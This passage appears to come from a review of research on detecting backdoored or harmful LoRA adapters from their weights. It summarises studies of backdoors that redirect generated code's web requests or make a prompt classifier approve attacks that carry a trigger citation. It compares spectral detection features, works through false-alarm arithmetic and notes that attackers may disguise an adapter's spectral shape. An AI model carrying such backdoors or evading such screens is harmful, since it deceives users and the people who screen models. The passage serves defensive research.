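These rates apply to prompts, but to screen adapters we need to know what share of harmless adapters would be flagged. The method also requires running the model, and it can reveal only behaviours that appear in the conversations examined. Still, it offers good evidence that strong directions reflect what a model has learned. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through instruction-trained versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama and had a language model describe the conversations at the extremes of each direction. Emoji featured in 26 of Qwen's directions and in one or two for each of the other models. On 50 new prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its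 answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

The number of directions related to a subject does not measure how much training the model received on it. Mathematics made up about 5 to 8% of OLMo's sampled fine-tuning data but featured in only 1.5% of its directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the mathematics data may not have changed the model's behaviour much, since OLMo remained poor at mathematics.

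Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for backdoors without running any text through the suspect model. A script listed the words that the weight changes affected most, and a language model judged whether the list fitted the update's stated purpose. The backdoor made generated code send web requests to a different address. The method flagged 40 of 47 fully fine-tuned copies of the small model Gemma 3 270M that had the backdoor, and 7 of 320 that did not. It flagged none of 48 LoRA adapters with the backdoor, but the same language model caught 41 of them when given a comparison of the models' outputs on six example tasks.

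### Larger tests on backdoors and images

Backdoored adapters are easy to make in large numbers. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced a collection of backdoored and harmless adapters and a classifier that takes their parameters as input. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026), Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues used fewer features. They computed five statistics, including the norm and the largest singular value's share of the total, for each of four attention matrices in a single layer. For each of three base models, they calibrated a logistic regression on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, then classified 50 new adapters of each kind without error.

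The test was easier than real screening would be. The harmless test adapters were trained on different slices of the same datasets as the harmless calibration adapters, and both sets of backdoored adapters used the same two triggers. Even with no false alarms among 50 harmless adapters, the actual false-alarm rate for each base model could be almost 6%.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) examined whether such a screen still works when the model changes. The adapters classified prompts as safe or as attacks, and the backdoor made them approve any attack that began with a certain technical citation. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, how much the update's norm varied between matrices, after adjusting for their dimensions, was alone enough to perfectly separate 30 backdoored adapters from 4 clean ones. The lowest backdoored value was only about 1% above the highest clean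 one.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC of this feature fell to about 0.65. Changing the random seed moved the feature's value by up to 6.4 millionths, while varying the amount of poisoning with the seed fixed moved it by at most 2.7 millionths. On the smaller model, the screen also failed when the adapter rank changed. The threshold set at r = 16 missed every backdoored adapter at r = 8 and flagged every clean one at r = 32.

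A test that ran the model transferred better to other models. Lelle put about 40 phrases in front of the prompts and looked for any that changed the adapter's verdicts. The threshold from the 1.5B model correctly classified all seven 7B adapters and all four Llama 3.2 1B adapters tested. However, only two of these eleven adapters were clean, and some of the phrases resembled the trigger.

Africa and colleagues used the strongest output direction to identify each image adapter's subject. They trained only on harmless substitutes, such as adapters for faces of different ages, so they never had to create abusive material. Their main collection had 957 adapters in seven subject categories. The table compares the studies' AUCs by type of feature.

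| Study and comparison | Size | Shape | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul, inverted harmlessness or helpfulness | 0.28 | 1.00 | – |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, backdoors, three models | 0.57–0.65 | 0.75–0.83 | – |
| Lelle, backdoors, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.89–1.00 | 0.52–0.92 | – |
| Lelle, backdoors, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53–0.70 | 0.58–0.66 | – |
| Africa and colleagues, image subject | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

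The 0.96 figure comes from the eight largest singular values in each layer, so it reflects size as well as shape. No one kind of spectral feature works best in every case. For backdoors, shape was more informative than size in one study, but size was more informative on Lelle's smaller model.

The image study has the best controls for the training recipe. Africa and colleagues randomized the rank, learning rate and optimizer for each adapter, and a classifier could not recover any of these from the directions. When they shuffled the subject labels, performance fell to chance. A detector trained on age produced no confident false positives on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures. A method that looked for unusual adapters did no better than chance at picking out the age adapters, so detecting them required labelled examples.

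Adapter weights predict some properties better than others. Han and colleagues used the weights of Llama-3.2-3B adapters to predict their accuracy on a school science test, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on held-out adapters. When they tried to identify which emotions featured in an adapter's training data, the AUC was only 0.61.

### Ten harmful adapters in a thousand

Even a good screen raises mostly false alarms when harmful adapters are rare. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 adapters, of which 10 are harmful, and its screen detects 90% of harmful adapters and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The screen catches 9 harmful adapters but also flags 0.05 × 990 ≈ 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the 59 or so adapters it flags are harmful.

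At the rates Bulut measured for full fine-tuning, the same platform would flag about 30 updates, 8 or 9 of them harmful. If a screen detects 90% of harmful adapters, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% for half the adapters it flags to be harmful. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 330 harmless test adapters, even if the screen flagged none of them. Paul had 10 harmless adapters in total, and Lelle set the original threshold with only 4.

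A weak screen can still save work, because the platform could run behavioural tests on only the 59 flagged adapters instead of all 1,000. If those tests had the same error rates as the screen and their errors were independent of the screen's, about 8 harmful and 2 or 3 harmless adapters would remain flagged. The harmful adapter that the screen missed would never be tested, so an unflagged adapter is less likely than average to be harmful but could still be.

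### Controls for a credible screen

Harmful and harmless adapters should come from the same base model and training method, with matching ranks, learning rates and numbers of steps. Each group needs many seeds. All versions of a run should go in the same set, either calibration or test, and whole datasets should be reserved for testing. Another test should leave an entire training method out of calibration, after checking that its adapters produce coherent text. The spectral classifier should also beat one that uses only the update's norm and r.

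The screener should fix the threshold in advance and measure false alarms on several hundred harmless adapters from other developers, including some whose intended changes resemble an attack. When Bulut told the reviewer that the change of web address was intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 updates, so a screen may need information about an adapter's purpose as well as its weights.

The test should also include attackers who know how the screen works. Tian and colleagues found that moderate changes to an adapter's singular values often barely affected its accuracy, so an attacker may be able to disguise its spectral shape with little loss of accuracy. Directions should be harder to disguise. The age detector of Africa and colleagues withstood rescaling, rounding and added noise, but they also found two moderately effective ways to evade it, whose details they withheld.

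None of these screens has been shown to predict emergent misalignment. Paul measured compliance with harmful requests, and the backdoor studies looked for a planted response. A harder test would be to train adapters on the insecure and educational versions of the insecure-code experiment, with the same settings and many seeds, and compare their scores with the misalignment rate measured on each finished model. Each model needs its own measurement because the educational version is not always safer.
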